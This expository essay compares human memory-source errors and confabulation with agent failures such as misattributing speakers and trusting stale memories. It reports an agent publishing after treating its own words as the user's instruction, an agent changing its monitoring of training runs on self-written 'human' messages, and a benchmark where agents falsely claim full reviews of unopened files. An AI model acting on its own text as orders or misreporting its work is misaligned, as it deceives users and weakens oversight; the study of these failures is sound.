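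A person with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.50 has almost the same d', about 1.64. They separate the two kinds of word about equally well but say "imagined" much more readily. If the two rates are equal, d' is 0, however high the hit rate is. A negative d' means the person tends to give the wrong source.

In a second experiment in *Testing continuum models of psychosis*, people had to remember whether they had said a word aloud or only in their heads. Their average d', a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 1.68 for words they had completed themselves and 1.04 for words they had read in full. This fits the idea that mental work leaves traces that help people identify the source of a memory.

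### Patients who deny their paralysis

Some people who are paralysed on one side after a stroke are unaware of the paralysis or deny it, a condition called anosognosia for hemiplegia. In *Reality monitoring in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues (2009) suspected that these patients confuse movements they intended with movements they made, and that the confusion might extend beyond movement.

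Their first experiment therefore used drawings. Participants read a word such as "pen" and then either saw a drawing of a pen or imagined one inside an empty circle. Later they had to say which they had done. In *The role of reality monitoring in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues tested 10 patients who denied their paralysis, 7 paralysed patients who did not, and 20 healthy people of similar age. The patients who denied their paralysis did clearly worse than both other groups. Among the 70 possible pairs of one patient who denied the paralysis and one who did not, the patient who denied it did better in only about 6.

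In the second experiment, participants performed an action such as pointing to the door, imagined performing it, or watched the experimenter do it, and later had to say which. Patients who denied their paralysis again did worst, but there were only three of them. The other paralysed patients also did worse than healthy people, so some of this difficulty may come from damage to the motor system.

The drawings are the more informative test. A patient who believes his arm works will naturally say he moved it, so his mistakes about actions could result from the denial. But that belief would not make him think he had seen a drawing of a pen when he had only imagined one. Mistakes about the drawings therefore suggest a wider fault in reality monitoring, though the study cannot show that this fault causes the denial.

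In *Action-monitoring impairment in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Saj, Vocat and Vuilleumier (2014) found the mistake this account predicts. They asked patients to make or imagine movements with each arm. The five patients who denied their paralysis remembered making movements with the paralysed arm when they had tried and failed. These patients also made more errors about movements they had made with the healthy hand.

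An agent could make a similar mistake. Suppose it writes "next I will run the full test suite," works on something else, and then reports that it ran the suite. The context contains the plan but no test results. Catching the error requires a check that distinguishes a plan to run the tests from a tool result showing that they ran.

### The word-pair task with language models

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave a version of the word-pair task to six models that anyone can download in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 or 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and the other two were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, and Llama 4. In some trials the model received both words and had to repeat the second. In others the second word was blank, and the model had to fill in its own. The model then had to say whether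 the second word was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

In the first experiment, which asked about each word's source in the same turn or shortly afterwards, all six models identified every one of their own words. Most of them also leaned towards answering "internal," so this doesn't prove that they could tell the two sources apart. When the questions were spread over several turns, the smallest Gemma identified all of its own words but only 48% of the supplied ones, while Llama 3.3 identified all of both kinds.

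Many errors began before the models were asked where a word came from. The models sometimes wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one, which the researchers call a reading hallucination. When all the questions came in one turn, the smallest Gemma did this in 63% of trials with a supplied word. If the model then says that it came up with the word itself, it is arguably right.

The second experiment added a delay. Each model first worked through 10 or 20 word pairs, half with the second word supplied and half with a blank for the model to fill. Then it received the first word of each pair and had to say where the second had come from. The researchers ran each condition 200 times per model. Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 76% of the supplied words and 38% of their own.

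Guessing would give 50% on each, so the average of about 57% is only slightly better than chance. The models now leaned towards "external," as people do. In 376 of 400 runs, one version of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma labelled all of its own words as supplied. Most models had a d' near zero. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with 2.01 on the shorter lists and 1.62 on the longer ones.

The d' scores suggest that most of the models did better on supplied words than on their own words because they tended to answer "external". A model that gives that answer most of the time will do well on supplied words and badly on words it generated, even if it has no information about the source. This explanation is simpler than the one Ranjan and colleagues give, which takes the better result for supplied words as support for Johnson and Raye's account, in which perceived items leave richer detail.

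### What feedback changed

In half of the runs, each new message began with feedback on whether the model's previous answer was right. With feedback, accuracy on the models' own words rose from 38% to 57%, but accuracy on supplied words fell from 76% to just over 56%, so the overall average barely changed. Feedback mostly made the models less likely to answer "external," without making them better at telling the sources apart. It also made reading hallucinations more common.

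Individual models reacted very differently to feedback. On the shorter lists, the smallest Gemma's d' fell to −0.95, so it named the wrong source more often than the right one. Llama 3.3's d' rose from 2.01 to 2.28, but its confidence became misleading. The researchers measured how often a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative. Llama 3.3 scored 0.34 with feedback, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

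This score is low largely because the model was more confident about one kind of word than the other. Among supplied words, its confidence tracked correctness better with feedback than without. The confidence ratings therefore carried some information, but a user who doesn't know each word's true source can't separate the two kinds before interpreting the ratings.

Across all six models, confidence after the delay was almost useless for spotting wrong answers. Confidence in right and wrong answers differed by an average of 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Feedback seems to help people more. Ranjan and Odegaard (2024), in *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow*, found that telling people how accurate they were, rather than how fast, improved both their source judgements and their sense of their own accuracy for imagined items.

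### How far the result applies to agents

These models are smaller and older than those behind current agents, and the best one did much better than the rest. Single words are also simpler than the bug reports, search results and code that an agent handles. The models had to reply with only a judgement and a confidence rating, so they could not first write out the relevant part of the conversation. A model that can do so might score higher.

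The researchers also left the maximum context length at their software's default. If a conversation exceeded that limit, the software may have dropped the earliest pairs, and the model's answers about them could only be guesses. Longer lists and added feedback would both make this more likely. Missing text may therefore explain some of the decline.

If the text was all there, the models' failure is more striking than a human one, because the conversation recorded the source and they did not need to infer it from vividness or effort. A short program could have answered every question by finding the first word and checking whether a blank followed it. Having a record did not guarantee that it would change the answer, just as HW kept his story after hearing what his record contained.

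### How an agent's labels get lost

A scaffold normally stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that marks it as the developer's instructions, the user's input, the model's own output or a tool result. Before the model reads the list, a chat template turns it into one text, with special markers where each turn begins and ends. Training teaches the model to treat text differently depending on the marker before it. An agent working from its full, original context therefore has a role label on every statement, which human memory lacks.

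But the label shows only how a piece of text entered the context, which may differ from where the text first came from. Several ordinary operations separate the two:

| What happens | Where the content came from | Label it has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold replaces old messages with a summary | User, tools and the model itself | One label for the whole summary |
| The agent saves a note and loads it in a later session | Often the model's own conclusion | Stored memory or a tool result |
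| The agent writes a guess into a file and later reads the file | The model itself | Tool result |
| A user pastes in a log, an email or an earlier answer from the model | Someone or something else | User |

Suppose an agent that is fixing a bug writes, "The failure is probably caused by the time zone setting," but never tests this. When the context fills up, the model's summary includes the line "cause of failure: time zone setting," without the word "probably" or the label showing who wrote the claim. The agent then states in its final report that it traced the failure to the time zone setting, and nothing left in the context contradicts it. A summary could keep the distinction between guesses and observations by recording who made each claim and on what evidence, but an ordinary summary may not include this information.

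Without labels, a model would have to judge from a statement's qualities whether it was observed, as people do. An exact error message with a line number looks more like an observation than a vague remark does, but this is weak evidence because a model can invent a plausible line number as easily as it can copy a real one. Checking whether a saved note is still true is a separate problem, closer to what reality filtering does in people.

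Some scaffolds also delete the traces of mental work, because their chat templates remove the model's written reasoning from earlier turns. A commenter on a forum post by Young points out that the template for the Nemotron models does this by default. Another describes losing an important file that Claude Sonnet 5 had fetched while reasoning, and suspects the same cause. A conclusion can then stay in the context without the reasoning that would show the model inferred it.

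### Agents that take their own words for the user's

Users have reported agents making this mistake even when nobody had summarised the conversation. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to preview an article and list its five worst errors. The agent found five real errors, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the article without fixing them. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

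In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer argues that this is a different kind of problem from hallucination or giving an agent too many permissions. The distinction is reasonable because the agent did not invent the instruction when Dwyer questioned it. The words were already in the conversation, but the agent was wrong about who had written them.

Young reports a related fault in Claude Code when it runs unattended to monitor the training of other models. Between checks, it sometimes wrote a message that began with a label for a human speaker, then acted on the message. Some of these messages were instructions to change how it was monitoring, and it made the change.

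At least two faults could produce Dwyer's exchange. The scaffold may have stored the model's words under the user's role, so that the agent correctly read a wrong record. Or the scaffold may have stored them correctly and the model misread them, which would be a failure of reality monitoring in the model. Checking the roles in the stored messages would show which fault occurred. In Young's cases, the model apparently wrote the speaker label as ordinary text. If the scaffold still stored that text as the model's output, a program could have detected that the message was false even though the model did not.

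A product can also mislabel a message when it passes search results to the model. In *Claude 3.7 again thinking I'm showing it inofrmation*, a bug report to the search company Kagi, a user complained that the model treated its own search results as material the user was showing it, and kept returning to them after the conversation had moved on. This probably happened because the product put the results in the user's turn, though the report does not establish this.

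These are all anecdotes from users who noticed something odd. They show that the confusion occurs in working agents and can lead to real actions, but not how often it happens. Users also probably notice mainly the conspicuous cases. Dwyer knew he had not written the instruction to publish, but a user might easily overlook a guess that an agent introduced with "as you mentioned" in a long report.

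### Knowing who spoke is not enough

Even a correct label identifies only the speaker, who may be guessing. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to a user's wrong guess. It took tasks from six existing benchmarks and added a plausible but mistaken suggestion, worded as an opinion, such as "I think the issue is in..." The original tasks remained solvable, and in five of the six benchmarks the agents had tools they could use to investigate.

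Performance fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest relative drop was on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67% to 36%, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell only from 68% to 62%, so models differ a good deal in how much a bad suggestion misleads them. A system instruction that warned agents about such suggestions helped only partly.

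The suggestions in *XYEval* came from the user's side of the conversation, so the agents could follow them without mistaking who had spoken. They needed to treat each suggestion as an inference to test. If agents often follow a user's tentative suggestion without checking it, they may do the same with a guess of their own that they wrongly attribute to the user, which makes that misattribution more serious.

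## Telling current facts from outdated memories

Knowing where a memory came from does not show whether it is still true. One of Schnider's patients was a retired psychiatrist in hospital with a burst brain aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery). She believed she worked at the clinic and kept leaving therapy sessions to see her patients. Another, a young lawyer with brain inflammation, searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court.

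The psychiatrist really had treated patients, and the lawyer had gone to court. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* traces most such confabulations to real experiences, usually habits. Telling perceived events from imagined ones would not have corrected the two patients' ideas. Schnider's view is that they had lost the sense of whether a memory applies now, which reality filtering normally provides.

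### The repeated picture task

Schnider's group measures this sense with a memory task. Participants watch a long series of pictures, some of which appear more than once, and say for each picture whether they have already seen it in the series. In the first run, familiarity is enough, because any familiar picture must be a repeat. The experimenter then shows the same pictures in a different order, and participants must again say "yes" only to repeats within the current run. Every picture now looks familiar, so someone who relies on familiarity will wrongly say "yes" to a picture the first time it appears in the second run.

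Healthy people find this easy. In *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016) tested 19 adults, who started the second run straight after the first. When an item appeared for the first time in a run, they correctly said "no" 98% to 99% of the time in the first run and 96% to 97% in the second.

Amnesic patients who did not confabulate also kept up their performance from run to run. Patients who acted on their confabulations wrongly said "yes" much more often in the second run, even after a break of 30 to 60 minutes. The two groups had equally severe amnesia, so poor memory alone does not explain the difference. The more of these errors patients made, the more confused they were about the date, the place and their own situation. Patients stopped confabulating as their performance on the task recovered.

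Schnider acknowledges that the task has limits. One patient was so wary of the second run that he said "no" to every picture and made no false positives. When the testers told him that correctly spotted repeats would also count, he made the usual errors. The task may predict confusion poorly when researchers choose patients by disease without matching them for memory loss. It also does not cover all confabulation, since most patients who confabulate only in conversation or in answer to questions have no filtering deficit.

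### An early signal and a link to extinction

Recordings of healthy people's brain activity suggest that the filter works very fast. In the first run, responses to new and repeated pictures began to differ about 400 to 600 milliseconds after a picture appeared. In the second run, pictures appearing for the first time in that run stood out earlier, at 200 to 300 milliseconds, because they lacked a negative voltage at the front of the head that all other pictures produced. Schnider concludes that the brain determines whether a memory applies to the present before the person recognises what the memory is. This could explain why patients are so sure of their false ideas. But because the recordings come from healthy people, they do not show that losing this signal causes confabulation.

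Schnider links the filter to extinction, the unlearning of a prediction that has stopped coming true. An animal that has learned to expect food after a cue will stop responding to the cue once the food stops coming. Monkeys with damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, the region at the base of the frontal lobes implicated in these patients' confabulation, are slow to stop. Some cells in this region fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. Schnider proposes that the human brain uses the same signal to mark a memory as no longer current. The psychiatrist kept expecting to find her patients, and the lawyer kept expecting to find her judges, even though they never did.

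To test this idea, his group asked amnesic patients to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. The patients who confused reality learned the rule as well as the others, but they had more trouble switching when the target moved to the other face. Across all patients, this difficulty correlated strongly with disorientation, but other cognitive measures did not.

### A wider failure of source memory

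Turner, Cipolotti and Shallice (2010), in *Spontaneous confabulation, temporal context confusion and reality monitoring*, gave the picture task to three patients who confabulated spontaneously after aneurysms. They reproduced Schnider's result but doubted his explanation. When they tested the patients' memory for when things had happened, they found no sign of earlier memories intruding into the present. In a reality monitoring task, the confabulating patients tended to call imagined events real, while non-confabulating patients with aneurysms of the same artery did not make this error.

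Confusion about time cannot explain that error, because an imagined event never happened. Turner and colleagues therefore proposed a general failure of source memory. On this reading, patients fail the second run because they cannot tell whether a picture is familiar from that run or the first.

Schnider replies that source memory tasks require slow, deliberate judgement and have failed to separate confabulating patients from others, though part of his evidence is unpublished. He also argues that filtering comes first, and that when a thought passes through the mind, the brain stores it again, marked as real or as fantasy. Without the filter, a patient would store imaginings as real and later mistake them for events. This proposal, which *Simultaneous Reality Filtering and Encoding of Thoughts* takes up, conflicts with the source monitoring framework, in which memories carry no such marks.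 But it means both accounts can explain why Turner's patients called imagined events real.

Healthy people seem to have separate processes for reality filtering and for judging the source of a memory. According to *Get real*, source judgements are slower and less accurate than reality filtering, and the brain activity that accompanies them starts at about 400 milliseconds. This does not settle which process the patients had lost, but recording patients' brain activity during both tasks would help. If Schnider is right, confabulating patients should lack the early signal, and their source judgements should improve when it returns. A patient with a normal early signal who still failed both tasks would support Turner. A patient who failed the second run but reliably told imagined events from real ones would be evidence against a general failure of source memory.

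### Agent memories without dates

An agent with stored memory faces a problem like the one in the second run. To find relevant notes, many scaffolds turn the question and each note into lists of numbers and pick the notes whose numbers are closest to the question's. For example, an agent might store a note that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe, and later another that he rides for TotalEnergies. A search for his current team would rate both notes about equally relevant, because similarity, like familiarity, does not show which one applies now.

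Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, measured this with 892 real facts that had changed over the years, such as people's teams, employers and political parties, and reported results on 468 of them. A plain similarity search put an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Murshed then compared two memory systems that put the same statement first for every question, and 98.9% of the time it was the current version. One system also returned the outdated versions below it, and the other had removed them. Two language models answered from the top five statements, with and without the year attached to each:

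| Outdated versions | Qwen2.5-14B, no years | Qwen2.5-14B, years shown | GLM-4.6, no years | GLM-4.6, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned below the current one | 32.7% | 98.3% | 68.4% | 95.7% |
| Removed | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.2% |

Without any statements, the models answered only 8.8% and 24.4% correctly, so they were mostly not relying on what they had learned in training. Nearly all the errors caused by outdated versions disappeared once the models could see the years, so they were able to choose the current fact but had lacked the information to do so.

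Without years, Qwen did worse than guessing between two versions would have, probably because it inferred the statements' age from their order. Another method, which sorted statements newest first, did 22.9 points worse than the plain search. When Murshed reversed that order, the method did 13.9 points better than the plain search.

In working products, the memory software can cause the same problem by not passing dates to the model. Murshed tested several systems on 150 of the facts. The two tested versions of Mem0 did not return the dates for which a memory was valid. Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search did not use these marks. When Murshed changed the search to use them, the share of correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

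### Dates that models do not use

Telling a model the order of its memories does not always stop it from using an outdated one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, numbered the memories and told the models that a higher number meant a newer statement, which replaced any older one it contradicted. For each of 74 questions, they gave the model the newest statement of the fact and three unrelated statements, then replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated version of the fact. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 100% correct to 44.6%, and Qwen3-14B from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 new errors, the models gave the outdated answer.

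The memories in this test were artificial, and the outdated ones often matched common knowledge. In one pair, the earlier memory correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the later one named Thomas Kyd. A model that answered "Beaumarchais" may have ignored the order of the memories or relied on its training instead of an implausible memory. *CMI-Mem* (2026) gives the same warning about scores on this benchmark. The much better results in StaleBench, which used real facts, suggest that prior knowledge explains part of the drop, although the two studies also used different models and formats. Repeating the test with unfamiliar names would separate the two causes.

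Another test asked whether models notice that an earlier tool result has become too old to use. An agent that looked up a share price an hour ago should look it up again, but it has no reason to check the radius of the Earth twice. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, wrote 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already called a tool, and varied how much time passed before the user's last question. People judged whether the agent should call the tool again. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement and scored 18 models by

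score = (hit rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

A fresh call counts as a hit if people wanted one and as a false alarm if they did not. Guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the models had nothing to show them how much time had passed, and the best scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%.

Most models reacted to the timestamps by calling tools more often in both kinds of case, so they became more cautious but not much better at telling outdated results from usable ones. The Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. A reminder to consider the elapsed time had little or no effect, but training on examples improved scores greatly, so the models could learn the skill. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

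A model can also notice a conflict without acting on it. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (*When Facts Change*, 2026) studied conflicts between what a model learned in training and newer text in its context. Smaller models rarely detected the conflict. Larger ones detected it but did not act on their own judgement of how likely the fact was to change.

### Changes that the user never states

Often nobody tells an agent that a memory is out of date. A user who once said that he cycles to work may mention months later that he has broken his leg. Nothing in the second message contradicts the first, but an assistant should stop suggesting bike routes. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios of this kind, with three questions about each. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, the second presupposes that it does, and the third is a request for help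 that doesn't mention it, such as planning a commute.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2% overall. When the new information concerned the same fact as the old, such as a lease in another city, it identified the change 92% of the time when asked directly, but when a question assumed the old fact, it rejected the assumption only 30% of the time. For indirect changes, such as the broken leg, the figures were 69% and 14%. On requests that mentioned neither fact, it scored 71% for direct changes and 55% for indirect ones. The model could often identify an outdated memory when asked, but usually did not check unprompted.

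Dedicated memory software did not solve this. LightMem, the best existing system, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions. Yet even when the model had received the new information, it wrongly answered 99% of the questions that assumed the old fact. Chao and colleagues then built a prototype that compares each new piece of information with stored memories and marks those that no longer hold. With the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. On ordinary requests that mentioned neither fact, it scored only 32% for direct changes and 43% for indirect ones.

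Every scenario in STALE contains a real change, so the scores do not measure how often a system would discard a memory that was still true. Murshed found this error in a reimplementation of ERASE, a method that lets a model rewrite or delete old memories when a new one arrives. When the weaker of two models made the edits, the returned memories contained no version of the fact being asked about for 13.3% of questions. The model had deleted facts about people and organisations that the new memory did not mention.

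Sometimes an agent cannot know which memory is right. *MoM* (2026) tested 140 cases in which two reports gave different locations for an object, with no sign of which was newer or more reliable. In such cases, the agent should report the conflict. The memory system Graphiti kept both reports as valid in only 10.7% of cases, and its answers matched the location later confirmed half the time. A system that stored both reports as plain text detected the conflict in 96.4% of cases, but after a later check established the correct location, it gave that location only 57.1% of the time. A system that recorded the outcome of the check as a final decision did so 97.9% of the time.

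In StaleBench and STALE, a new statement makes a memory out of date, whereas extinction begins when an expectation fails. For example, an agent may have a note that a project's tests are in a certain folder, then search the folder and find it empty. It may find the tests elsewhere and finish the task, but unless it or the scaffold also corrects the note, it will begin the next session by looking in the empty folder again.

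## Noticing evidence that contradicts one's own report

An agent may follow a note to a folder, find the folder empty, and still keep the note. People can also keep a belief despite much plainer evidence. Patients with anosognosia for hemiplegia, the denial of paralysis after a stroke, may say they can lift the paralysed arm, and some who try and fail say they have just lifted it.

### Denying a paralysed arm

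*The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) describes a standard bedside interview. The examiner asks how the patient's left arm is and whether the patient can move it. If the patient says yes, the examiner asks them to touch the examiner's hand with that arm and then say whether they did it. Some patients notice their paralysis only when they attempt an action, which clinicians call emergent awareness. Others accept that they have had a stroke but still say that they can move, even after failing in front of the examiner.

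Estimates of how many patients have anosognosia for hemiplegia, or unawareness of their own paralysis, after damage to the right side of the brain range from 15% to 54%, depending on the method. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* (Gainotti, 2023) attributes part of this range to timing, because many patients recover within three months. Some researchers found that the rate fell from 44% to 20% as time since the injury increased. Damage to the left side of the brain can also cause the condition, but it often impairs language, so spoken interviews miss cases. On a test that used drawings, 40% of 33 patients with left-sided damage showed signs of the condition.

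The denial is also inconsistent. A patient may acknowledge the paralysis when asked and then deny it a few moments later. Some who say that both arms work still compensate for the paralysis, for example by opening a bottle with one hand while gripping it between their legs.

### Comparing an intended movement with an actual one

Most theories of the condition start from how the brain controls movement. According to *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error*, they rely on comparators, processes that check motor commands and intentions against predicted and actual sensations. When someone intends to move, the brain sends a command to the muscles and predicts how the movement will feel. A comparator checks this prediction against the sensations that arrive. The brain uses small differences to adjust the movement without the person noticing, but a large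 difference makes the person aware that something went wrong. If the comparator fails, the difference goes undetected, and the patient can judge the movement only from the intention and the prediction.

In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* (2020), Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues produced a similar error in people who were not paralysed. Their 12 patients were awake during surgery for brain tumours and kept turning a small handle with the right hand. Eight of them also reported on the movement as they made it, saying "OK" while it went well and "STOP" when they had difficulty. The researchers briefly passed a current through either the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, or the area that receives sensation from the hand. Stimulating either area could stop the hand.

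The patients always said "STOP" when current applied to the sensory area stopped the hand, but they said "OK" in eight of nine trials when current applied to the premotor cortex stopped it. The researchers excluded trials in which the current also disturbed speech. To avoid that problem, they asked four more patients about the movement just after the current ended, and in all four trials the patients said they had continued it.

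The researchers ran few trials and didn't check for false reports by including trials without a current. The evidence is still causal, because they switched the error on and off. The patients had no long-standing belief about a paralysis to protect, so neither stubbornness nor fear explains what they said.

The comparator account explains a false report about a movement the patient has just attempted. It does not explain why the belief lasts for days, even though the patient keeps falling and doctors and relatives say the arm is paralysed. Explaining that requires a theory of what happens to the evidence after the patient has noticed it.

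### Noticing a failure without learning from it

Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, treat this as a problem of weighing. People combine what they already believe with what they observe, and give more weight to whichever seems more reliable. The researchers express this with a standard formula for belief updating:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (observed result − old estimate)

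The weight w, which lies between 0 and 1, is the reliability of the observation divided by the combined reliability of the observation and the old belief. Suppose a patient rates his ability to put on gloves at 8 out of 10, then tries and rates the attempt at 0. If he trusts the belief and the observation equally, w is 0.5 and his new estimate is 4. If he trusts the belief four times as much, w is 0.2 and his new estimate is 6.4, so he still expects to do fairly well next time despite having seen himself fail completely.

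Kirsch and colleagues tested 26 patients whose left side was paralysed after a right-hemisphere stroke, 11 of whom had anosognosia. Each patient rated how well they could do an everyday task that needs both hands, such as putting on gloves, cutting food or buttoning a shirt. They then tried the task for up to a minute, rated how well they had done, and rated again how well they could do it. They did this once with the objects on their left and once with different objects on their right. The position mattered because many such patients also have neglect, a tendency to ignore the side of space opposite the brain damage.

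Before trying, the patients with anosognosia rated their ability much higher than the others did. After trying, most recognised that they had failed, about equally well on both sides. The sides differed only in the last rating. Most patients kept to the low rating they had just given on the right, but their estimates rose again on the left, where only three of the 11 kept to what they had observed. One patient, still sure of being able to put on gloves, explained, "I just could not do it now," and said it would be no problem at home.

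The researchers then compared two ways of setting w. One used the patients' own confidence ratings, and the other gave the observation less weight when the patient's neglect was more severe. For the left side, the version based on neglect predicted the final ratings better. The evidence is thin because there were 11 patients and each made a single attempt on each side. Neglect also cannot be the whole explanation, because patients with anosognosia still deny their weakness when an examiner holds the paralysed limb in the half of space they attend to.

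Like HW, these patients had the evidence and made the comparison, but the result did not change what they said next. The patients in surgery failed at an earlier step because they never detected a difference. A patient with anosognosia may have trouble detecting a difference, trouble changing what they say in response to one, or both.

### Patients who may not want to know

Some neurologists suspect that the denial is partly motivated. Joseph Babinski, who named anosognosia in 1914, noticed that some of his patients had feared paralysis for years before it happened and then seemed unconcerned by it. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, supports the view that the brain damage can impair patients' ability to regulate emotion, so that they deny a disability because they cannot bear the distress of knowing about it. Gainotti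 cites a patient who became more aware of his disability after watching videos of himself, but found this so distressing that he tried to avoid further sessions.

His distress is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who learns that half of their body is paralysed will be upset, whether or not they had been avoiding the knowledge. The patients who grip the bottle between their legs provide stronger evidence, since some part of their brain is using information that they deny. But that does not prove a motive either, because in the split-brain patients, the hand was also guided by information that the patients could not report.

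### What treatment achieves

*Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) found nine treatment studies published since 2006, with 24 patients in total. Two methods seemed most promising, and the evidence for each comes from four patients.

In video replay, patients watch a recording of themselves trying to move. They see the failure as another person would, at a time when they are not trying to move. One patient regained awareness at once and kept it, and two others improved. The fourth improved dramatically but relapsed. In error-based training, patients attempt tasks they cannot do and then analyse with a therapist what went wrong. In the one study of this method, awareness improved in all four patients, who had had their strokes long before.

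Treatments aimed at neglect did less. Prism glasses, which shift what the wearer sees to one side, reduced one patient's neglect but left the anosognosia unchanged. Stimulating the balance organs through the ear brought only temporary relief.

None of the nine studies was a randomised trial, and anosognosia often fades without treatment. Spontaneous recovery is less likely to explain the improvement after error-based training, because those patients were past the period when most people recover. Both methods give patients the same evidence as everyday life, but in a form that is harder to dismiss. The video removes the intention to move, which patients might otherwise mistake for movement, and the training makes them draw a conclusion from each failure.

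### Agents that report reading files they never opened

An agent's transcript is a permanent record of what the agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents' final reports match their transcripts. Their OverclaimBench test gives an agent a large set of files to review and asks for a one-page brief that includes how it scoped the review. The five scenarios are a security audit of a billing service, a review of computing infrastructure, a decision on whether to release payment software, a check of 240 files of mathematical proofs, and a plan drawn from a software team's backlog of 519 documents.

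All the tasks were feasible, no tool was broken, and the instructions did not encourage cheating. The files for each scenario fitted into every model's context, and the largest set took up 76% of the smallest context. The researchers ran eight commercial models in their makers' own scaffolds and four downloadable ones in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

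A program checked which files each agent had opened. It leniently counted a file as opened if even one line unique to that file appeared in a tool result. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). A language model then compared the final report from each of these runs with the list of unopened files. The agent falsely claimed a full review in 409 of the 774 runs (52.8%), did not mention the gap in 213 (27.5%), and admitted it in 152 (19.6%). Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds of report misleading, and together they account for 80.4% of the incomplete reviews.

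The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, so all its misleading reports were explicit false claims. Grok-4.6 made such claims in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews but did not mention the gap in 65.9%. A check for false statements alone would miss most of Grok's misleading reports.

An agent that skips a few irrelevant files might do no harm. To measure the harm, the researchers had planted between one and four serious defects in each scenario, such as a backup job that reports success while failing. They then counted how many the agents missed:

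| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. The misses came mostly from not reading, rather than from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, partly because many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot. But their users knew that the review was incomplete and could ask for the rest, while users who received a false claim of full review had no reason to ask.

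Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If they were simply losing count near the end of a long job, the false claims should have been concentrated among the nearly complete reviews.

These rates come from demanding tasks that Smyth and colleagues designed to make thoroughness difficult, because smaller sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. Five scenarios are too few to estimate how often agents overclaim in ordinary work, but the problem does occur there. The researchers cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes where the agent acted against what the developer wanted.

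### Delegation and expected text

To see whether dividing the work of reading hundreds of files would help, the researchers either required the agent to use subagents or forbade it in a further 1,200 runs with six of the models. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the agents reported 69.6% of the planted defects instead of 49.9%. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

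With delegation, misleading reviews fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose, but this may partly reflect which reviews were left, since delegation fixed many of the others. For Claude Opus 5, only six were still incomplete. Even so, an agent that receives only its subagents' summaries has less to check its report against. If a summary omits something, the final report can omit it too without the agent seeing any sign of it.

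Agents also missed defects in text they had read. The researchers gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof. In some runs, the model approved the proof and restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change. It also stated in these runs that every step had a justification, although the faulty step, and only that step, had none. The error resembles the Moses illusion, in which people answer the question they expected instead of the one they received. It also fits the formula for belief updating, with a strong expectation about how such proofs go and little weight on the words in the file. The researchers offer these cases only as examples and do not say how common they are.

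### When a tool returns nothing usable

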